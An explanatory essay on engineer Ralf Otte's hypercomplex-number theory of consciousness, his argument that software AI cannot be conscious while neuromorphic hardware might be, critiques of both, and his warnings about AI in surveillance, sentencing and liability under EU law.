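# Ralf Otte on machine consciousness and the limits and dangers of AI

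## From industrial data analysis to a physical theory of mind, 1992 to 2016

Ralf Otte, a German engineer and author of popular books on artificial intelligence, holds that AI running as a program on a digital computer, which he calls "software AI", can never be conscious. He thinks machines with other kinds of hardware could have a rudimentary consciousness.

Both claims rest on Otte's theory of what consciousness physically is. He began work on it around 2006, after many years of analysing data from industrial plants, published a book-length version in 2016, and was still revising the mathematics in October 2026.

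### Power plants and random generators

According to AbeBooks' *Ralf Otte* page, which draws on his own website, from 1992 to 2004 Otte headed an international company's centre for data mining, the search for useful patterns in large stores of recorded data. He took a doctorate on neural networks in 1998, ran a Swiss data-mining firm from 2004 to 2015, and then became a professor of automation technology and AI. He teaches at the Technische Hochschule Ulm.

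In 1997 Otte worked for ABB Kraftwerksleittechnik, the power-plant control business of the engineering group ABB. *New Approaches of Process Visualization and Analysis in Power Plants* (Otte and Goser, 1997) describes a way to see the condition of a whole plant at once. A plant can produce hundreds of measurements, and an operator who looks at them one by one can hardly judge whether a boiler is starting up as it should. Otte and Goser fed the measurements into a self-organizing map, a neural network that learns to place similar plant states close together on a flat grid. A start-up appears as a line across the grid, and the operator can compare the line of a new start-up with that of a known good one. Patent Leaderboard's *Ralf Otte* page lists four US patents in his name. ABB's patent company holds three of them, including one on the display of such maps.

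Otte, Otte and Kaiser (2004) described such techniques for industrial users in *Data Mining für die industrielle Praxis*: decision trees, neural networks and clustering methods for finding unknown relationships in data a factory already stores. The cover of a later handbook by Otte, Wippermann and colleagues, *Von Data Mining bis Big Data*, advertises an outlook on "Mind Data", an odd phrase for a manual on industrial practice.

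Otte told the history in a September 2020 podcast, transcribed in *In der heutigen KI ist kein Geist* (Wendland, Lahn and Vetter, 2021). In 2006 or 2007 the owner of the Bühler Group, the Swiss company where Otte then worked, asked him whether thought alone could influence material processes. Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research, a laboratory at Princeton University, had been asking volunteers to influence random-number generators by thought. Otte found the idea absurd, and his team rebuilt the experiment. Several hundred people watched a screen and tried, for prize money, to make a generator produce more ones or more zeros, depending on the team's target for the day. Some succeeded, but the result for the whole group was not statistically significant, and Otte allowed that the successful participants might be outliers.

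If 300 people try, and success means a result that luck brings about one time in twenty, about fifteen will succeed by chance alone. Otte nevertheless said later in the same conversation that in individual cases people "could" do it, given motivation and fortunate circumstances, but his data do not support that. In a joint replication with groups in Freiburg and Giessen, published in 2000, the Princeton laboratory found deviations an order of magnitude smaller than in its earlier work, and they were not statistically significant.

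Otte can raise his arm whenever he wants to, so an intention moves matter every day. He kept wondering how the mind could do this if it is immaterial.

### An inference from what scanners miss

Otte (2024) explains his answer in *On a heuristic approach to the description of consciousness*. He postulates that experience really exists, and exists objectively, in that his readers' consciousness does not depend on his own. He argues that whatever exists objectively must have a physical side. When someone looks at a green wall, their brain tissue contains electrical, magnetic and chemical signals, but no part of it turns green. The person still sees green, so the green must be stored somewhere, and stored information needs a physical carrier.

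Instruments do not detect this carrier. EEG, which records voltages at the scalp, and functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, detect the neural activity that accompanies the experience but not the experience itself. Otte argues that present-day instruments register only states whose energy is a real number, and concludes that the energy of the carrier is very probably not a real number. He calls such a state a hypercomplex system state, after the hypercomplex numbers, which extend the complex numbers (a + bi, where i·i = −1) by further units.

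The whole theory depends on the last step, which is weak. Otte supports it with two comparisons from the history of physics, but both work against him. He points out that electric and magnetic fields were once impossible to measure too. But their energy turned out to be real, and physicists had only lacked the right instrument. He also notes that no one can observe the path of an electron inside an atom, but ordinary quantum mechanics describes the electron without a new kind of energy. Something can therefore be unobserved, or even unobservable in principle, when every energy involved is a real number.

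The green wall does not help much either. A digital photograph of the wall leaves no green spot on the memory card, and nobody concludes that the picture has a non-real energy. Otte would fairly reply that no one *experiences* the picture on the card, but then his argument rests on experience rather than on the missing green. This is the old disagreement about whether experience is anything more than a brain state. Many scientists and philosophers think it is not. In their view, a scanner describes the brain state from outside, the person is in that state, and nothing else is needed to carry the experience. Otte rejects this view, and in the conversation that Wendland and colleagues transcribed he said that he regards mind as something that really exists and differs from matter. That is a starting point of his theory, and the scans do not establish it.

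### The algebra of 2014

If conscious states have non-real energies, describing them requires non-real numbers. Hertig, Höhmann and Otte looked for suitable ones in *Hypercomplex Algebras and their application to the mathematical formulation of Quantum Theory* (2014). Quantum mechanics describes a free particle by a wave e^(i(px − Et)), where p is the momentum and E the energy. They wanted similar waves whose values lie entirely outside the real numbers. These waves had to oscillate, solve a version of the Schrödinger equation (which describes how quantum states change in time), and permit the Fourier transform, which turns a description by position into one by momentum.

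The quaternions, the best-known hypercomplex numbers, fail this test. The Fourier transform requires an element e inside the non-real part that behaves there like the number 1, so that e·e = e. This can be rearranged as e·(e − 1) = 0, which means that two nonzero numbers have a product of zero. That never happens in the quaternions, but it does in the bicomplex numbers, which the Italian mathematician Corrado Segre described in 1892. The team wrote these numbers with four units, 1, i, j and k, and three rules are enough to multiply them: i·i = −1, k·k = k and i·k = j. The order and grouping of the factors make no difference, so the other products follow from these rules: j·j = (i·i)·(k·k) = −k, i·j = (i·i)·k = −k and j·k = i·(k·k) = j. The multiples of 1 and i make up the ordinary complex numbers, called the complex part here. The multiples of j and k make up the j-k part, where Otte places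 the mind.

In 2024 Otte called finding this algebra a kind of discovery and described the j-k part as new. This overstates the novelty, since the team found a convenient set of units for a number system more than a century old, as Hertig and colleagues themselves explain.

Within the j-k part, the products are k·k = k, k·j = j and j·j = −k. If we write 1 for k and i for j, these are the rules of the complex numbers, so the j-k part is a second copy of them. Every calculation in one copy has a counterpart in the other, so nothing in the internal mathematics of the j-k part could make its waves unmeasurable while ordinary waves are measurable. The unmeasurability comes from outside that mathematics, because Hertig and colleagues required a purely non-real part in order to describe systems that nobody can measure directly. They also write that it is false to equate real with measurable and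 imaginary with unmeasurable, since the real part of an ordinary wave function is no more measurable than its imaginary part. Ten years later, Otte relies on something very close to this equivalence when he writes that a wave with a real energy value is measurable and that a hypercomplex value could mean that the phenomenon is unmeasurable in principle.

The non-real energy can also be read as a real one. The j-version of the energy operator differentiates a wave with respect to time and multiplies the result by j. For the wave ψ = k·e^(j(px − Et)), differentiation brings down a factor −jE, and multiplication by j turns this into −j·j·E = kE, which gives kE·ψ. The energy can be read from this as kE, which is not a real number, or as the real number E, because k acts as 1 on everything in the j-k part and kE·ψ therefore equals E·ψ. Hertig and colleagues noticed this, called the value ambiguous,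 and suggested that the true novelty might lie in the operators and not in the waves. They did obtain unambiguous k-valued results for average energies, after choosing a suitable definition of the average, and left the physical meaning to later work. Otte's 2024 article cites their paper for the imaginary energies but does not mention the ambiguity.

### How mind would move matter

In his 2016 book *Vorschlag einer Systemtheorie des Geistes* (Proposal for a systems theory of mind), which followed a first attempt in 2011, Otte used the algebra to propose a solution to the mind-body problem. He summarized its thesis in the podcast, saying that wave functions with real energy describe matter, wave functions with non-real energy describe mind, and a "super wave function" describes the two together, because they never occur separately.

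The theory then needs a link between them. Without one, Otte concedes, he would have constructed a "ghost world" that has no influence on anything and that no science could investigate. For the link he cites the 2016 book and offers a small calculation. Start with an ordinary complex wave, e^(ix) = cos x + i·sin x, and multiply it by k. Because i·k = j, this gives k·cos x + j·sin x. Now multiply by a wave from the j-k part, k·e^(jy) = k·cos y + j·sin y, and collect terms:

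e^(ix) · k·e^(jy) = k·cos(x + y) + j·sin(x + y) = k·e^(j(x + y))

The two phases x and y add together. Otte takes this as a sign that changes in the "energyless" functions can cause changes in the complex, measurable ones, and vice versa.

It is not such a sign, because the result contains only k and j. It therefore lies entirely in the j-k part and adds nothing to the complex part. Multiplying anything by an element of the j-k part always gives a result in the j-k part, and Hertig and colleagues remark that a factor k, once in an equation, can never be removed.

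The product of two bicomplex numbers a + u and b + v, where a and b are complex and u and v belong to the j-k part, is ab + (av + ub + uv). Everything in the brackets belongs to the j-k part, so the complex part is ab, just as it would be if u and v were zero. The j-k part therefore never alters the complex part, however many additions and multiplications are performed. If the algebra suggests any direction of influence, it is from matter to mind. Otte needs mind to influence matter, so he would have to add a law of nature that the algebra does not contain.

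In Otte's account, hypercomplex states might influence matter by shifting the phases of quantum waves. This would change the probability amplitudes, the complex numbers from which physicists calculate how likely each result of a measurement is. Different probabilities would lead to different results, so a mental process could set off a material one.

Otte acknowledges that a cause without energy seems to violate causality and perhaps the conservation of energy. He answers that physicists already accept events for which no one can find a cause, such as the moment at which a particular radioactive atom decays. If the cause lay in a hypercomplex process, it would exist but remain undiscoverable. Since the influence passes only through events that physicists already treat as random, he sees no conflict with either principle.

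This works for a single event, because nobody knows why the atom decayed just then and so nobody can rule out a hidden reason. But experimenters can measure probabilities by counting events. Suppose a mental state raises the chance of some quantum event from 50 to 51 per cent. In a hundred thousand independent trials that makes about a thousand extra events, more than six times the usual random scatter, which any competent laboratory would notice. So either the frequencies shift, which is a testable departure from standard quantum mechanics, or Otte's shifted probabilities do not exist. Experimenters looked for such a shift in the random-generator trials and did not find one. That does not refute the theory, which places the effect in brain tissue and not in a separate device, but Otte offers no measurement from brain tissue.

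Mental influence could also violate energy conservation. If mental states made high-energy results more frequent, the average energy over many runs would rise. Otte could avoid this by restricting the influence to the relative phases of states with definite energies, which would leave the energy statistics unchanged. He uses phase shifts as his example but does not state this restriction.

He writes that the view is too unusual to accept without proof, and that nobody yet knows whether the interactions occur in nature or are mathematical oddities. Still, he argues that hypercomplex states arise wherever quantum phenomena do, which is everywhere, so machines have them too. The engineering problem is to use them, and for that he looks to neuromorphic computers, whose hardware is itself a network of artificial neurons. He suspects that even ChatGPT may already use such states marginally. He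 also conjectures that they are independent of place, so that what one system has learned might become implicitly available to another far away. He leaves open how this would be consistent with the no-communication theorem, the result that entangled particles cannot carry messages.

### The paper of October 2026

Otte (2026) returned to the algebra, this time as sole author, in *A Minimal Bicomplex Extension of the Complex Scalar Algebra of Quantum Mechanics*. He looked for the smallest number system with commutative and associative multiplication that contains both the complex numbers, intact, and a second copy of them. He also required that multiplying a number in the copy by any number in the system give a result in the copy. The smallest such system has four dimensions, two for the complex numbers and two for the copy, and the two planes share only zero. Such a system must also contain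 non-zero numbers whose product is zero.

He then assumes that the copy also has its own unit k, with k·k = k, and proves that the bicomplex numbers are the only four-dimensional solution. Multiplying k by i must give some combination pk + qj. Multiplying by i again must give −k, so p² − q² = −1 and 2pq = 0. Hence p = 0 and q = ±1, which gives the 2014 rules apart from the sign of j.

The proof is sound, and it shows that the choice of algebra was not arbitrary. It identifies the smallest number system for someone who wants a second copy of the complex numbers, but it gives no reason to think that nature contains such a copy.

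Otte claims far less about the physics than he did in 2024. He calculates probabilities from the complex component alone, by the standard Born rule, so every prediction of quantum mechanics stays the same. An entangled pair of particles acquires a mirror image in the j-k part and keeps its correlations. He maintains, correctly, that kE and E are different elements of the full algebra, and leaves open whether the difference has any physical meaning. The product of e^(ix) and k·e^(jy) appears again, and he now calls the relation "purely algebraic". He also considers a condition that would hold the sum of the two phases constant, so that a change in one would compensate for a change in the other. An action of mind on matter would require an extra law of this kind, but he states that he assumes no physical mechanism for the condition.

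The paper does not mention consciousness. Otte does not retract his 2024 interpretation in it, but that interpretation depends on shifted probabilities, which the 2026 framework cannot produce without an added mechanism.

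## Why software cannot be conscious and other machines might be: the case of 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, Otte wrote about the practical consequences of his theory for general readers. Otte (2019), in *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies*, explains the algorithms behind AI to readers who know school mathematics. The opening chapter, *Einführung in die Thematik* (2019), distinguishes weak AI, which simulates human intelligence for practical purposes, from strong AI, which would have consciousness, feelings and a will. He writes that weak AI is already everywhere, but that there is no accepted theory of how to build strong AI. He rules out that consciousness will simply appear once programs become complicated enough, just as stirring organic molecules into a glass of water does not create life. He thinks consciousness might be possible in the distant future on a different kind of computer.

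By the podcast of September 2020, Otte had neuromorphic computers in mind as the machines that might become conscious. In *Maschinenbewusstsein* (Machine Consciousness), Otte (2021) argues that software AI will never match central abilities of human intelligence, but that elementary consciousness will arise almost unavoidably in neuromorphic computers. Campus Verlag set the book's release for 15 September 2021. According to the publisher's press text, software can reach only thinking and learning, the lowest two of five levels of intelligence.

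The first two chapters define the terms and describe the AI of 2021. Chapter 3 presents the science of consciousness and the hardware, and chapter 4 is set in an imagined 2040, when conscious machines have spread. Chapters 5 and 6 are about joining machines to living cells, which Otte considers the real danger. In the last chapter, on animals, he asks whether people can still deny consciousness to an earthworm if they can build a conscious machine from dead minerals.

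### Simulating an ability and having it

The whole book depends on a distinction between simulating an ability and having it. Otte concedes that the difference does not matter in most applications, but it does when a partner says "I love you", because the listener wants the sentence to be true. Siri, in his account, matches patterns of sound to subprograms and understands nothing.

The distinction between a simulation and the real thing is obvious for a storm, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But a simulated addition gives a real sum, and Otte gives conflicting answers about which of the two thinking resembles. In the first chapter of *Maschinenbewusstsein* he limits "thinking" to logical thinking, because programmers can express that in mathematics and run it on a computer. By this definition, a computer that draws a valid conclusion is thinking. In the introduction, however, he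 complains that even highly intelligent politicians and executives believe AI can really think. If the computer meets his definition but still doesn't really think, it can only lack the experience of thinking. The distinction therefore assumes that software has no experience, so it cannot also be evidence for that claim.

He treats perception the same way. He takes it to mean subjective experience, and advises against stretching the word to cover changing voltages in a circuit. By this definition, a machine without consciousness perceives nothing, but we cannot infer from this which tasks it will fail at. Otte told a large carmaker that its self-driving cars "drive completely blind" and would never be fully autonomous with this technology. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man whose primary visual cortex had been destroyed on both sides by strokes. He reported seeing nothing,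 yet he walked down a corridor and around the obstacles in it. A corridor is much easier than city traffic, but the man used visual information without any experience of seeing that he could report.

### The six limits

The most compact version of the case comes from a talk in Jena in December 2023. According to Otte (2023), in *Kann KI ein Bewusstsein haben?*, software AI has six insurmountable limits:

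1. It does not understand what it does.
2. It cannot infer all truths.
3. It cannot learn universally valid knowledge.
4. It perceives nothing.
5. It has no feelings.
6. It has no will.

Otte lists AI's need for large amounts of data and its errors outside the range of the training data separately, as practical hurdles. Only the limits on inference and learning are based on mathematics or logic.

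The limit on learning is the problem of induction. Suppose a program has found a function f that fits n data points, at x₁ to xₙ. Then f(x) + c·(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) also fits them for any nonzero number c, because the added term is zero at every observed point. The two functions differ everywhere else, and the data don't show which is right. This argument is correct, but it applies to people too. Europeans who had seen only white swans wrongly concluded that all swans were white. People rely on assumptions, for instance that simple rules are more likely, and programmers can build such assumptions into software.

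Otte also overstates a result in AI's favor. He writes that since 1989 there has been an "ultimate proof" that neural networks can learn everything that is learnable at all. George Cybenko and others proved that year only that a large enough network with a single layer of neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. This means that suitable connection strengths exist, not that training will find them.

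Otte calls the limit on understanding the "paradox of syntax and semantics". The classic argument for it is John Searle's Chinese room of 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for the symbols. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them. Critics usually reply that a single component need not understand what the whole system understands, just as no single neuron understands German. Searle's premise that following rules for symbols never adds up to understanding is a philosophical claim without a mathematical proof.

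Otte argues that perception, feeling and will all require consciousness, which software lacks. But he does not think consciousness is enough for feeling or will. In chapter 5 of his book he denies both to conscious machines too, and in Jena he allowed such machines only perception, the lowest level. The summary of his undated keynote at the University of Luxembourg, *Beyond algorithm based AI concepts*, likewise stresses that human consciousness depends on bodily experience. The theologian Joachim Weinhardt took a different view in the podcast's closing discussion, *Das große Staffelfinale*, transcribed by Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021), where he said that a machine conscious of its own states can suffer.

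So most of the list amounts to the claim that software is not conscious. Apart from his physical theory, Otte argues that AI consists of mathematical procedures and that the idea of a personality arising from mathematics is laughable. But a running program is also a physical process in a chip. Physicists can describe a brain with equations too, and nobody concludes that the brain is only mathematics. The glass of water doesn't support his claim either. Life did once arise from organic molecules under the right conditions, and those who believe in conscious software also think it needs the right organization, not just complexity.

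Otte's argument is stronger when he separates intelligence from consciousness. The two occur together in people, but this may be only a correlation, so a very intelligent system might have no experience and a simple one might have some. This removes a common reason for expecting software to be conscious, but it does not show that conscious software is impossible.

### Gödel's theorem

Otte returns to the limit on inference more often than to any other. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that arithmetic contains more truths than can be proved from any one set of axioms.

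A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer could check every proof. Suppose such a system, F, covers elementary arithmetic and is consistent, so that it never yields both a statement and its negation. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then construct an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "F contains no proof of G". If F did contain a proof of G, F could also prove that this proof exists. That would prove the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore contains no proof of G, which is what G states, so G is true.

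*Grenzen der KI* (2025), a book chapter on the limits of AI, connects this with a limit on programs. If one formal system could prove every mathematical truth, a computer could search through the proofs to find out whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case.

In the conversation that Wendland and colleagues transcribed, Otte went on to argue that humans are superior to machines. He said that computers can only carry out logic, and that everything on a machine is provable because otherwise nobody could implement it. But he held that there are infinitely more truths than provable ones, and that people can deal with the unprovable ones. He concluded that machines must never decide about people.

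The philosopher John Lucas made a similar argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, whom Otte cites as an influence, developed it from 1989. The standard reply is that F itself can prove "if F is consistent, then G", and a mathematician who wants to assert G outright must also know that F is consistent. There are good reasons to believe this for ordinary arithmetic. But suppose that some system H captured everything a particular person could ever work out in mathematics. To see that H's own Gödel sentence is true, this person would have to know that H is consistent. Nobody knows that about their own reasoning, and people contradict themselves fairly often. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

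Otte's premise that everything on a machine is provable is also mistaken. If a program prints "the next swan will be white", one can prove that it prints this sentence for a given input, but this doesn't prove anything about the next swan. A computer follows its rules exactly, but those rules can include instructions to guess, to generalize from examples and to revise its guesses later, as a neural network does in training. Gödel's theorem restricts machines that assert only what they can prove from fixed, consistent axioms. Turing said in 1947 that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent.

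People rely on things they cannot prove, as *Grenzen der KI* observes of everyday decisions. A program that forecasts the weather also relies on things it cannot prove.

Otte uses the argument for *self*-consciousness, which he regards as a form of self-reference, so it has little to do with whether software is conscious. When a listener asked why he wants to build conscious machines, he answered that plain consciousness is much easier and that he does not need Gödel for it.

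### Memristors that look outward

Wendland asked Otte about panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has mental properties. "I believe exactly that," Otte replied, saying that mind permeates every piece of matter. He raised the objection that this seems to make a laptop conscious too, and answered that elementary mental processes become consciousness only when a structure integrates them. Each memory cell in a digital computer holds a 0 or a 1, and whatever mental process occurs in it stays in that cell.

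For integration he wants to use analogue neuromorphic computers. Many engineers also call a digital chip neuromorphic if its circuits form a neural network, but Otte considers such a chip no better than ordinary memory. His design uses memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. A voltage V across a memristor with conductance G (the inverse of resistance) produces a current G·V. If several memristors feed the same wire, the currents add up to G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …, which is the weighted sum used in an artificial neuron. The strength of each connection is therefore a physical state of the material. Otte argues that quantum effects in the material determine this strength, and that the network can therefore use mental processes at the quantum level.

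But quantum physics also explains the conductance of a copper wire and the working of every transistor. The artificial neuron receives a current, which a digital program can calculate to any desired precision. Otte would have to find something that the memristors do and the calculation leaves out. He hoped to show it through the performance of a five-euro neuromorphic chip, which would recognize traffic lights and pedestrians with a tenth of the neurons or fewer. Such a chip would be very useful, but it would be evidence of consciousness only if someone could rule out ordinary reasons for its efficiency. One such reason is that analogue networks do not have to move weights between memory and processor.

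Otte explains the advantage by saying that such a machine could "look outward". People see a chair where it stands, outside their heads, whereas a computer's data about the chair remain in its memory. He first described this as the brain projecting its images onto the objects, but withdrew that description when Wendland asked how the projection works. He then said that nothing leaves the head. In his account, the non-energetic waves in the neurons have no location, so the distinction between inside and outside does not apply to them, and they are connected with the object from the start. He calls this "coincidence" and avoids the word "entanglement" because physicists would object that entangled particles need special preparation.

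I cannot reconcile this with ordinary mistakes of vision. In a mirror, people see a lamp behind the glass, where there is none, and in dreams they see rooms that do not exist. In these cases the apparent position must come from how the brain processes its signals, and the same process can explain the chair. A robot that works out where a cup is and picks it up has also connected its data with a place in the world. The robot may lack the experience of seeing, but that was the original question.

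The Jena slides add quantum computers as a second suitable kind of hardware and propose a test. Two quantum computers, one in Germany and one in the United States, would run without any contact or entanglement between them, and Otte would check whether special calculations on one affect the results of the other. He says this does not contradict the no-communication theorem because the machines are not entangled. But standard quantum mechanics predicts independent results for two such machines, so the lack of entanglement would make any effect an even clearer contradiction of standard quantum mechanics. The test, which had not yet been run in December 2023, could produce a result that counts against him.

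### Is this physicalism?

Otte sets mind apart from matter, and on the Jena slides he calls conscious processes immaterial. A physicalist who identifies experiences with brain states would reject both claims, though Otte also wants to explain consciousness by physics.

Otte answers such physicalists on the slides with a version of his green-wall argument, and adds that even imaginary colours would have to be stored somewhere. The philosopher Ullin Place had answered this kind of argument in 1956. An experience *of* green need not itself be green, just as the word "green" need not be printed in green ink.

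"Panpsychist" describes Otte better than "physicalist". He would count as a physicalist if "physical" covered whatever a future physics might include, but so would almost anybody. He also accepts the label "ontologist", which some philosophers had used as a reproach.

### Rival theories

Otte's main opponents are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes an animal withdraw and learn. On this view, the material doesn't matter, and suitable software could be in pain. David Chalmers defends a related view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, so it would be strange if the experience faded unnoticed. Otte replies, as many critics of functionalism cannot, that the brain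 uses consciousness as a second data store, so digital chips could not respond in the same way and the person's abilities would decline. This makes his position riskier and more interesting, because digital systems that perform well could refute it.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopt the functionalist assumption as a working hypothesis. In a report of 2023 and an article of 2025, they derive indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories and check whether AI systems have them. One indicator is a "global workspace", which makes information available to many specialized subsystems at once. In 2023 they found no strong candidate for consciousness, and no obvious technical barrier to building a system with the indicators. Otte would regard each of these features, in software, as a good simulation. But he gives no comparable list for neuromorphic machines, and since he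 thinks hypercomplex states cannot be measured directly, it is hard to see how he would tell whether such a machine was conscious.

Otte's disagreement with integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, seems to rest on a misunderstanding. Wendland described the theory to him as the idea that a self-driving car becomes conscious once it integrates enough information about its surroundings, and Otte called this completely wrong. But the theory is about the physical causes inside a system. It measures how far the whole system constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. Clever software does not raise this measure, which is very low for ordinary digital hardware.

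The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Carroll introduces on his podcast as an advocate of the theory, therefore also denies that digital computers can be conscious. He appeared in the same German series a month after Otte. The title of Koch and Wendland (2020), *Bewusstsein ist eine kausale Kraft und kein cleverer Programmier-Hack*, means "Consciousness is a causal force and not a clever programming hack". In Sentientism's *Christof Koch and IIT*, he describes consciousness as "a state of being" and not a computation. Koch, too, allows that neuromorphic hardware with the right connections might be conscious. Otte similarly requires a structure that integrates separate processes, but he does not define a quantity for integration, as Tononi does. The theory is highly contested, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

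Otte also disagrees with people who think that consciousness requires life. At the round table that Wendland and colleagues published in November 2021, he predicted machine consciousness within ten years. The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs answered that a refrigerator will never feel too warm, however many modules and feedback loops engineers add, because it has no elementary sense of itself. We know such a sense only from living things, which maintain and rebuild themselves through their metabolism. Fuchs called the idea of conscious AI a pure assertion without any evidence.

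The philosopher Thomas Metzinger told the group that conscious machines might be impossible logically, under the laws of nature, or only technically. He took Fuchs to be arguing that they are logically impossible. Otte's claim that software can never be conscious must be about the laws of nature, since it depends on what digital hardware can do with hypercomplex states. His appeals to mathematics and to the meaning of "perception" make it sound like a claim about logic, but it is only as strong as the physics behind it.

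More recent biological accounts also treat the material as important to consciousness, but without Otte's physics. Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on the processes by which living bodies regulate themselves, and that people expect AI to be conscious partly because they confuse consciousness with intelligence. In 2026 Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed that brains differ from digital computers because they combine discrete signals with continuous processes, and because one cannot separate their computation from the living tissue that carries it out. Their proposal resembles Otte's preference for analogue hardware over digital chips, but it relies only on processes with ordinary, measurable energies.

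## Warnings about trust, surveillance and joining machines to living cells

Otte expects conscious machines but does not think they would be more dangerous than other machines. When Wendland asked him about this in September 2020, he said people can use any AI as a scalpel or as a knife, depending on the field of use. He was more worried about AI that already existed. In the conversation that Wendland and colleagues transcribed, he named face recognition, credit checks and software meant to detect crimes before they happen.

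### Decisions that only people should make

Otte wanted the public to choose the fields in which AI is used. Most people cannot judge an algorithm, he argued, but they can say whether they want one in a robot that helps old people or in a robot that fights. Wendland showed him a diagram by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which had advised the federal government in 2019 to ban algorithms with an unacceptable potential for harm. Otte agreed and went further, arguing that this potential exists as soon as anyone applies an algorithm to an individual person. He said it would be inhuman to let an algorithm decide whether someone goes to prison or gets an operation.

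This is too broad as a general rule. An implanted defibrillator uses an algorithm to determine whether to shock the heart, and the patient could die before a doctor had time to decide. Otte's argument from Gödel's theorem is also weak, because the theorem has no bearing on whether judges or surgeons decide better than software.

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig gave a better reason, at least for prison, in an article published alongside one by Otte in APuZ (2023), a magazine of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. She argued that machines can replace human decisions only where people can check how reliable the machines are. Suppose a court gives a defendant a longer sentence because software predicts another crime. The sentence makes it harder to find work afterwards, which changes the chance of another crime, so nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

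But a ban can also do harm. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018, from bail cases in New York City, that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These figures come from a simulation, but if they are even roughly right, a ban would keep people in jail unnecessarily.

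Wendland objected that research would simply move to countries without such bans. Otte replied that everyone is responsible for the direct and indirect results of their actions, so what others do is no excuse. He said the EU should refuse harmful uses on its own territory, including some in banking and insurance, without trying to police the rest of the world.

### Advice for general readers

Otte wrote *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz. Risiko und Chance für Dummies* (2021) for readers without mathematical training, after his family complained that his earlier textbook contained too many formulas. He holds that all citizens have a right to understand AI because it affects their lives so much.

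In the opening pages of *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz*, Otte warns that AI has become easy to use, so more and more laypeople use it without suspecting how badly it can be wrong. Neural networks find statistical relationships, which may not be causal. Checking for a cause costs money and people seldom do it, so false conclusions spread through companies and society, a result Otte calls "fake science".

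The book's part on surveillance includes a section on the detection of "dangerous persons, terrorists and innocent citizens". Innocent citizens belong in that list because even accurate software can flag far more of them than terrorists. Suppose cameras scan a million people, ten of whom are terrorists, and the software recognizes nine of the ten and raises a false alarm for one innocent person in a thousand. The police then get nine correct alarms and about a thousand false ones, so more than 99 per cent of the people they stop are innocent.

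Otte considers guidelines from governments or companies insufficient and demands binding laws, enforced worldwide. He asked for less in the podcast, and he does not explain who would enforce these laws. He also wants AI to undergo a regular "KI-TÜV", an inspection named after the German bodies that check cars. He writes that readers should fear the owners of AI rather than AI itself.

### What European law forbids

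Some of this is now law. The prohibitions in the EU's AI Act of 2024 have applied since 2 February 2025 and remained in force in late 2026. Companies that violate them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibited practices include harmful "social scoring" of people by their behaviour and the indiscriminate collection of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.

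The rule on predicting crime is narrower than Otte's objection. It forbids assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime *solely* from a profile or from personality traits. For example, the police may not flag a man as a future burglar only because of his age, address and debts. But they may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and forecasts of where burglaries will happen mostly remain legal.

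The Act also allows AI that assists judges or rates borrowers, but classes it as high-risk and requires testing, documentation and human oversight. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act does not cover military uses, including the combat robots Otte had mentioned.

An older law comes closer to Otte's 2020 demand that algorithms must not decide about people, though it is weaker. Since 2018 the EU's data protection regulation has given people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious consequences, except in some cases, such as when they consent. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

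### Simulation, blame and power

In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte traces many misguided uses of AI to a misunderstanding of what it does. He writes that if everyone knew that AI only evaluates data and understands none of it, managers would stop falling for empty promises and the European Commission would not discuss personal rights for robots. He considers Sophia, a humanoid robot with Saudi citizenship, a marketing stunt.

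Wendland described a similar danger in an interview for heise online's *Missing Link*. People might be so impressed by imitations of consciousness that activists win legal protection for something that does not exist. He also described the reverse, in which machines become conscious and their makers mistake this for a perfect imitation. Otte's advice guards against the first mistake, but if he is wrong about software, it would make the second more likely.

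According to Otte, large technology companies profit when people believe that AI has a mind. When a self-driving car kills someone today, the victim's family can hold the manufacturer liable. That would become harder if the manufacturer could blame the AI and let the courts "punish" it. In APuZ he imagined an AI that tries out weapons or puts dangerous medicines on the market while no human is legally responsible. He cited a 2017 European Parliament report that raised the idea of making advanced robots "electronic persons".

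At least one company has tried something like this. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. In Europe the idea had already lost support before Otte's book appeared, since the European Parliament stated in October 2020 that AI systems have no legal personality. New EU rules on product liability explicitly cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

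Otte's claim about the companies' motives has less support. In an opinion piece for Physik Journal (2025), he himself mentions that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn more freely about AI. Hinton had no manufacturer's liability to escape. A fear may also be justified even if a company profits from it.

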